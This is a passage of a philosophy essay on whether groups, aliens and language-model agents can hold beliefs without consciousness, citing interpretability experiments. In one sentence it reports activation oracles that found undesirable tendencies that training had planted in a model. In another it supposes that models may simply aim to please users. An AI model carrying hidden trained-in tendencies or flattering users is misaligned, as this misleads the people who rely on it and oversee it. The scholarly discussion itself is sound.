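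Smithies argues that beliefs are different because they have a rational role, meaning that they can be justified or unjustified and can give someone a good reason to act. He holds that a state can have this role only if its content is accessible to consciousness. Marasoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, examines Smithies's argument for this claim. Its first premise is that states with a rational role must be accessible to introspection, and its second is that all such states are either conscious or defined by their relations to consciousness. Marasoiu finds the second premise innocuous, so the argument depends mainly on the first.

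The partnership makes the first premise doubtful. An auditor could call its conclusion unjustified without supposing that the partnership can introspect. Smithies might reply that the auditor is really criticizing the partners. But the mistake lies in how the partners combined their votes. Each may have voted sensibly on each condition, and none of them expects the plan to work.

In a later paper, *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies argues that a disposition to feel convinced is also enough for belief. He imagines Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse but is not anxious and has no inclination to call the police. Smithies thinks we must say Karl believes this, because otherwise we cannot explain why he is irrational. If Smithies is right, a state can be a belief with almost none of the usual organisation.

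The transfer premise is that organisation is enough for intentionality, not that it is necessary, so Karl's case does not refute it. But the case makes it harder to treat organisation as the nature of belief. If Karl has a belief because of his conviction and the partnership has one because of its organisation, the two states have very little in common apart from being about something.

### Group beliefs that are not mental

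Baysan (2022), in *Are Propositional Attitudes Mental States?*, accepts that groups have beliefs but no experiences. He is a functionalist about belief. Information about the weather can cause a person to believe that it will rain this afternoon, and the belief can cause her to say so. In a person, brain states play this role. In a weather agency, some feature of the agency's structure can play it. Baysan concludes that beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes are not mental states at all:

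1. Some groups have, or could have, propositional attitudes.
2. A state is mental only if nothing but a minded being can have it.
3. A being is minded only if there is something it is like to be it.
4. There is nothing it is like to be a group.

Baysan calls this conclusion anti-psychologism. On this view, Freud would be right that the woman believed at three o'clock that the pharmacy closes at six, and James would be right that having this belief did not put her in any mental state. The belief itself is not mental even when the closing time comes to mind. Her experiences at that moment are mental, and they may produce the effects we attribute to the belief.

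Baysan argues for the fourth premise by answering the view that groups might be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States may well be conscious, because it processes information on a scale comparable to a conscious brain. Baysan replies that two things can process information in similar ways without being alike in consciousness. A critic could say the same about belief, since the weather agency is like a person only in what some of its states do. Baysan can answer that having a belief is just having a state that plays the right causal role, whereas this may not be true of consciousness. But he assumes functionalism about belief without arguing for it at length. Because functionalism is close to the strong reading of the kind premise, his argument relies on the transfer premise and so cannot support it.

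The third premise matters less. Someone who agrees with Brentano that intentionality is the mark of the mental will say that the agency has a limited kind of mind. Baysan admits that his disagreement with such a person is almost verbal. Both agree that the agency has beliefs, which Overgaard and Salice deny.

That denial may also be partly verbal. Smithies discusses David Chalmers's suggestion that removing consciousness from the concept of belief would leave "pseudobelief", which would explain most of what belief explains. Perhaps the partnership has only a pseudobelief that late opening will pay. We would still have to ask whether its state is *about* late opening, and if so, why. One plausible answer is that people consciously voted on the matter and can read the minutes. The partnership's state would then get its content from its members' conscious thoughts, and a defender of phenomenal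 intentionality could accept that.

A similar dependence leads Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, to deny that corporations really have beliefs. They suggest that a subject has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without citing someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette's movements might be as complex as a person's, but we would explain each one by what the puppeteer thinks about it. Likewise, if Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's action. On their view, the partnership could lack beliefs for a reason unrelated to whether it is conscious.

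### Aliens who may or may not be conscious

Aliens would avoid this difficulty, since nobody else's thoughts would control what they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced species making contact with us. They think we could plausibly know that its members have beliefs and desires while being unsure whether their cognitive structure is the right kind for consciousness. They use the example to argue against theories on which believing something partly means being disposed to have certain experiences.

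The claim about knowledge is plausible. Suppose the aliens trade with us, remember which of our ports close early, and leave sooner when they hear of a delay. Even without a theory of consciousness, we would readily say they believe that a certain port closes at six.

It does not follow that the aliens could have this belief without being conscious. People knew that their wells held water long before anyone knew that water must contain hydrogen. Similarly, we might know that the aliens have beliefs without knowing that they meet some condition every believer must meet. If we later discovered that only conscious subjects can have beliefs, we could infer that the aliens are conscious. Alternatively, a defender of the subject claim could say that we do not yet *know* that the aliens have beliefs, because we have not ruled out that they are zombies.

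The example does show that we can have good grounds for attributing beliefs without first settling whether a subject is conscious. This makes it hard to argue that the subject claim is an obvious part of what we mean by "belief". To learn about the nature of belief, suppose instead we found out that none of the aliens had ever had an experience. Overgaard and Salice would have to say that the aliens had never believed anything about the port, since nothing had ever seemed true to them. Baysan could say that the aliens had held their belief about the port all along, because the same state still explains why they left early.

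Our reaction to the original story cannot settle this, because the aliens in it may well be conscious. The resemblance that leads us to attribute beliefs to them is also some evidence that they have experiences, and this may be part of why we are confident that they have beliefs. Someone who remained just as confident after learning that the aliens had no experiences would be accepting the transfer premise, at least for belief, but would still need a reason to think it true.

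## Beliefs in artificial systems that may not be conscious

The alien traders are imaginary, but people already ask a similar question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users and engineers often explain the behavior of these programs in terms of what the programs know or want, and nobody has established whether there is anything it is like to be one. Unlike with the aliens, we can inspect every number inside a language model. We also know that it learned to produce text from the writing of people who had beliefs.

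Suppose the woman's office uses a program built around a language model to read email, keep notes and book couriers. Some weeks ago an email mentioned the pharmacy's hours, and the program stored the sentence "The pharmacy closes at six." One afternoon it processes invoices until 5:20, then sends a courier to collect a prescription. It sends the courier 15 minutes earlier if an email warns of roadworks, and sends nobody if someone has already collected the prescription. The woman behaves in much the same way, so we can ask whether the program, too, was in a state about the pharmacy at three o'clock, while it was processing invoices.

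In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether anything inside a language model represents the world, and whether the model has stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong and the evidence about action inconclusive.

### Weights, activations and notes

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, where the list for each word picks up information about the words before it. These temporary lists are the model's activations. The calculations also depend on the model's weights, which stay fixed while people use it. Engineers set the weights beforehand by training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them over a vast amount of text so that the model predicts each next word better. Further training usually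 adjusts them again so that the model produces answers that people rate highly.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's weights would encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode its occurrent ones. While a model translates a recipe, its activations may have nothing to do with France, but something in its weights will still make it answer "Paris" if it is next asked for the French capital. The existence premise is easy to accept here because training left something in the model that explains the later answer, as reading the notice did in the woman's brain.

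The likeness premise is harder to satisfy, because the weights do not respond to evidence as the woman's memory does. Grace Helton argues that a subject believes something only if she is able to give it up given strong evidence against it. If a user tells a model that a country has moved its capital, the model can use the new capital for the rest of the conversation, but its weights do not change, and it may give the old answer in the next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people also forget things, and that a model's activations do change in response to evidence. They allow that on Helton's view a model might have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. This would be awkward for the similarity argument, which starts from latent states, because a language model's latent states would be weaker candidates for belief than its occurrent ones.

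Stored notes avoid this difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that other researchers built in 2023 to act as residents of a simulated town called Smallville. Each program records what it observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". A language model scores the memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, and uses them to write a plan for the day. One program began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and included their answers in its plans.

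According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, if such a program believes something, the belief is most plausibly a sentence with that content in its memory stream. The office assistant would then have believed all afternoon that the pharmacy closes at six. If the stored sentence is a belief, it is because the rest of the program retrieves it at the right moment, combines it with other information and replaces it when the hours change. Storage alone is not enough, since the woman's diary also stores sentences but doesn't believe them.

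### Evidence of representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation drawn from different theories. Depending on the theory, an internal state may have to carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, or result from a process of selection.

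A 2023 experiment is an example of the evidence they rely on. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

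The activations therefore carried information about the board. But the model might not have been using this information, because a powerful enough probe could compute the position from a record of the moves alone. To check, the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is better evidence than the probe's results alone, just as seeing the woman leave earlier after the email about the buses is better evidence than finding a trace of the notice in her brain.

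The condition about selection is more controversial. Natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive, and training keeps weights that reduce errors in prediction. Training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters. On their view, a model's states could have the function of representing things. That would not be enough for Wakefield, who requires a function that comes from natural selection and a link to some conscious content.

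Some results are less favourable. Other researchers have found signs that the Othello model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules as well as by a general picture of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that models can do well on standard tests even when their internal maps of a city or a game are partly incoherent. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but depend heavily on context.

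They also set aside theories on which representation depends on phenomenal character, because it is hard to say whether an artificial system has any. This is reasonable given their aims, but it means their verdict cannot count against Searle or Pitt. Quine's problem also arises for the probe. The researchers used the label "black disc on this square", but the probe would have succeeded equally often with the label "stage in the history of a black disc on this square". The experiment shows that something inside the model is organised rather like a player's knowledge of the board. The kind premise is supposed to settle whether that is enough for the state to be about a board.

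### From representing to believing

Even a genuine representation need not be a belief. The mathematician who assumes a claim in order to refute it represents the claim without believing it, and a language model continues fairy tales as readily as encyclopedia articles. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

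- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about matters on which the model has good information.
- Coherence: the model should not, for example, represent both a claim and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the model should mark claims as true in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the marking should affect what the model does.

These conditions overlap with the tests we applied to the woman's latent belief. Coherence covers part of the belief's role in inference, and use covers its effects on action. Uniformity is an additional requirement. It excludes a model that has one mechanism for geography and an unrelated one for cookery, where the two share nothing that amounts to taking a claim to be true.

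An earlier experiment in editing a model succeeded only partly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations in a model called GPT-J that helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the model so that it produced "Rome" instead. Chalmers reports that the edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if a belief had changed. But when researchers began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not supply the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have affected what the model does with certain words, whereas a woman who learns that the pharmacy has moved to Station Road can also say what is now in Station Road.

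More recent work has traced how stored facts combine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations into "features", patterns that tend to occur with a particular topic or word, and mapped which features influenced which others. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active as an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones connected with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

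This is strong evidence of use, because changing the intermediate state changed the answer in the way its apparent content would lead us to expect. The process also resembles inference, since the model combined a stored fact about Dallas with one about Texas. In the same study, many of the same features were active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese, though separate processes produced each language's words. GPT-J, by contrast, had handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. But the researchers warned that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we should not assume that the rest of the model works as neatly.

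They also found that the model plans its rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit". This resembles an intention, which would also settle the goal of an action before the steps that lead to it. But the plan lasted for only one line, whereas the woman's intention to collect her prescription lasts all afternoon while she does something else.

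Another technique is to train a language model to take a model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In 2026 work cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that these "activation oracles" could detect undesirable tendencies that further training had put into a model, without having been trained to do so. The method could eventually help with what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of everything a system judges and aims at. But like a probe's success, an oracle's correct answer shows only that the information is present in the activations, and researchers must still intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

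None of these experiments shows how a model distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it merely supposes. Similarly, Chalmers says that current methods in general identify concepts better than they identify attitudes such as judging or wanting. Some researchers have reported an internal marker of truth in language models, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that those studies were flawed. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not settle whether language models have beliefs. The 2025 experiments strengthen the case for use and for some kinds of inference but leave uniformity largely untested.

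### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

Most theories of belief also require dispositions to act. On the interpretationist view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good enough sense of its behaviour. Language models mostly produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why someone who lived entirely through text could not have beliefs. They also mention coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, write and test programs, and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in one file and wants the tests to pass.

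Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for caution. A user sets the agent's goals. Training may have given the agent a mix of tendencies that no single set of aims explains. And models often respond differently to slightly different wordings of a question, so it is hard to see them as pursuing one goal by various means. They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, or perhaps a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers. They leave the question open.

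They also object that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. But the programs in Smallville keep a record from one day to the next, and so does our office assistant. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe current agents as language models inside software that supports memory and planning, so the software may supply some of the stability that a model lacks on its own. The whole assistant is a better artificial comparison for the woman's latent belief than the model inside it.

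A system's errors are a poor guide to whether it has beliefs unless we know what causes them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss the well-known trouble models had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", without separate access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd errors too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" although they know that it was Noah's Ark, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the story.

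These replies show that a few failures don't rule out belief, but they would be less convincing if failures were widespread. Suppose the assistant sent the courier in time when an email mentioned "the pharmacy" but not when it mentioned "the chemist's", and ignored the roadworks unless the sender put the warning in the first line. We would then have little reason to think that a single state with a single content explained its successes.

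### Belief without consciousness

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine the main theories of belief, almost all of which imply that agents like those in Smallville can have beliefs and desires. Interpretationism and the most common forms of dispositionalism refer only to what a subject is disposed to do and think, so on these theories such an agent can have beliefs whether or not it is conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism is an exception. It also includes dispositions to have certain experiences, so an agent without experience could be at best a borderline believer.

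This does not show that the theories are right. Philosophers developed them mainly to account for human beliefs, and every uncontroversial example of belief the theories had to fit came from a creature that is conscious or may well be. A theory may leave out consciousness because belief does not require it, or because philosophers could take it for granted. To apply such a theory to the assistant, we still need the transfer premise.

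List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. If describing a system in these terms usefully explains what it does, he takes that as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as we believe in gravity because it explains how things move. He disagrees with Dennett's suggestion that being usefully explicable in this way is all there is to being an agent. The evidence is good only if the explanation is clearly better than its rivals. An engineer can describe a thermostat more simply without saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, and List thinks the same is true of a chess computer. But a sufficiently complex system may be impossible to explain without such terms.

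A low-level explanation of the assistant's behavior is compatible with an explanation based on belief. The assistant sends a courier because electricity passes through its chips in a certain pattern, just as the woman gets up because her neurons fire. If Mill's or James's physiological account does not rule out her belief, an account of the assistant's circuits does not rule out its belief either.

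List treats consciousness as a separate matter from agency. He prefers definitions that build in few assumptions, so he defines agency without mentioning experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and argue that a system without experiences could in principle have a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, although they do not think any current system does. A Cartesian could accept List's definition and still say it leaves out what makes a state intentional. List acknowledges that some philosophers hold such views but does not try to refute them here.

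Chalmers suggests that we can postpone the dispute by attributing *generalised* attitudes to a system, such as goals and models of its surroundings, without claiming that it has a mind. Even a thermostat has these attitudes, since it can represent the temperature as sixty degrees and aim for seventy. Attributing *mental* attitudes, such as belief and desire in the ordinary sense, is a further step, and consciousness may or may not be relevant to it. Chalmers thinks that "belief" has several legitimate meanings, so that arguments about which systems really have beliefs will be partly verbal.

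Freud rejected a similar compromise, the label "psychoid" for latent states, because it hid their likeness to conscious ones. Chalmers's version is more useful, because engineers can study a program's goals without first agreeing about minds. But renaming the attitude doesn't settle whether a thermostat's state really represents the temperature or does so only in the way that Searle's water "looks for" the easiest route downhill. If it really does, a device that almost nobody thinks conscious has intentional states; if not, the thermostat has none.

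Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to apply mental terms to language models, but only terms for undemanding states. They borrow Jerry Fodor's view that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and causal role. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but they think Fodor's conditions describe a real, simpler kind of mental state. They call it "F-belief" and think language models may have it. They are much more cautious about consciousness, which they think demands more of a system.

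On this view, the woman and the assistant might both have an F-belief that the pharmacy closes at six, whatever else her belief involves. The proposal fits the similarity argument well, because it identifies what the two have in common without implying that they are alike in every way. But Fodor's definition requires a state that already has content. Someone who thinks that only conscious thoughts can give a state its content will accept the definition and deny that the assistant has any F-beliefs.

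### What the opponents deny

Critics who deny that language models have beliefs reject different parts of the similarity argument. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that reproduce statistical patterns from their training text without any model of the world. This challenges the likeness premise, because if the assistant only repeated familiar sequences of words, its stored sentence would not combine with news of the roadworks as the woman's belief does. Tests can partly settle whether language models represent the world, and the experiments on Othello and Dallas count against the general claim that they don't. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Someone completing sentences from a physics textbook would do better if she understood some physics.

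Another objection is that a system trained only on text has no connection with the things the text is about. Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate islands and learns from their messages to imitate either one's small talk. Then one of them writes that she has built a catapult. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not respond sensibly, because it has never encountered one.

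Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the words about trees and catapults were caused by trees and catapults, and that a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as physicists do about particles they cannot see. The woman also learned the closing time from words on a door. However, she has used doors and bought medicine, which may be why she could learn anything about a shop from the words. This objection denies either the likeness premise or the kind premise, depending on what we count as organisation. If we count a state's causes, including dealings with pharmacies, the assistant's state differs from hers in organisation. If we count only what goes on inside each of them, the objection is that organisation is not enough. Either way, the objection does not concern consciousness, and it is much weaker against models that also take in images or control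 robots.

A critic may accept that the assistant's states are well organised but say that their meaning comes from other people. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the meaning of a system's symbols could be its own, and not just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The stored sentence means what it does because of how English speakers use its words. Likewise, the assistant wants to fetch the prescription only in the sense that someone told it to.

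Someone can borrow a content from other people and still have it. Most of us know of Aristotle only through what others have written, yet we have beliefs about him. Chalmers suggests that language models may inherit meanings from natural language in a similar way. Goals can also come from other people. An employee who books couriers all day has goals that her manager gave her, but she has her own reasons for adopting them, such as her salary, and the assistant may have none.

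It matters more whether the assistant's states would affect anything if nobody were interpreting them. In our case they would, because the stored sentence moves the courier forward when the buses are slow even if everyone in the office has forgotten the prescription. The assistant therefore seems to have the independence from other people's thoughts that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require of a believer and find missing in corporations. The critic can answer that this independence concerns only what the states do, and that without English speakers the stored sentence might still move couriers but have no meaning. This answer denies the kind premise, and it needs support from a theory of content.

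Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have such a theory, and most versions of it imply that a system with no connection to conscious thought has no intentional states. They could still say that the assistant's sentence gets its content from its readers, and they could say the same of the partners' minutes. Searle's connection principle similarly implies that if the assistant could never have a conscious thought about the pharmacy, it never had an unconscious one.

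One can also hold that even consciousness would not give a machine's states intentionality. If the assistant had a faint experience of green whenever it processed the word "pharmacy", that would not obviously connect the word with shops that sell medicine. This position denies the kind premise, but it does not support the Cartesian either, since it implies that consciousness can no more supply intentionality than organisation can. Its defenders must say what gives a person's states intentionality. If the answer is a history of seeing, visiting and needing pharmacies, the objection reduces to the one about the octopus, and a robot might one day have that history.

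### Likeness that comes from human text

The likeness between a language model and a person also needs a different explanation from the likeness between two states of one person. The woman's latent belief resembles her conscious thought because both come from her reading of the notice, and because each can cause the other. Nobody shaped one to resemble the other, whereas engineers trained the assistant's language model to continue text as people would. We should therefore expect it to produce what a believer would write, whether or not anything inside it resembles a belief.

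Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a fact about a model's training undermines a mental explanation of its behaviour only if the two explanations compete and the fact about training explains the behaviour better. They plausibly compete when a model produces the sentence "I am in pain", because the training text is full of such reports, and this seems to explain the sentence completely. But predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small problem in logic. A model may have learned to solve such problems by learning to predict words, so pointing to its training does not show that it fails to reason.

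By the same standard, if the assistant produces the sentence "I know the pharmacy closes at six", that is weak evidence that it believes this, because people write such sentences constantly. Its response to the roadworks is better evidence, but stories in which someone leaves early because of traffic are common, and the program might be following their pattern. We could change the case until no familiar story fits, but Grzankowski and colleagues note that no one has a good account of how new a problem has to be before success on it rules out copying.

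Looking inside a system helps, because similar answers can come from quite different processes. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the examples. Later it developed a general method that represents the numbers as positions on a circle and gives correct answers to sums it has not seen. The network had learned to add, but few people add this way. From its answers alone, we might have wrongly concluded that it added as a schoolchild does.

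A language model's internal states may also resemble ours because of the text it was trained on. Researchers have found that the relations between colour words in some language models partly match people's judgements of how similar the colours look. People judge orange to be closer to red than to blue because of how the three look to them. A model that has only processed text could have learned the same pattern from the way people write about sunsets and fruit. Someone who thinks that our colour concepts depend on experience can therefore accept the result and say that the model reproduces the arrangement of those concepts without having the experiences that produced it in us.

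The Othello experiment is less open to this objection, because the model was trained only on lists of moves, with no human descriptions of a board. When the researchers left out of the training data all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model did just as well on those games as on the others. Its internal representation of the board is therefore unlikely to be copied from how people talk about Othello. But that representation does little except help the model predict the next move, whereas the woman's belief helps her make decisions about buses, coffee and the optician. Large models trained on human writing come closest to that range of uses, but they are also the systems in which it is hardest to tell how much of the likeness is copied.
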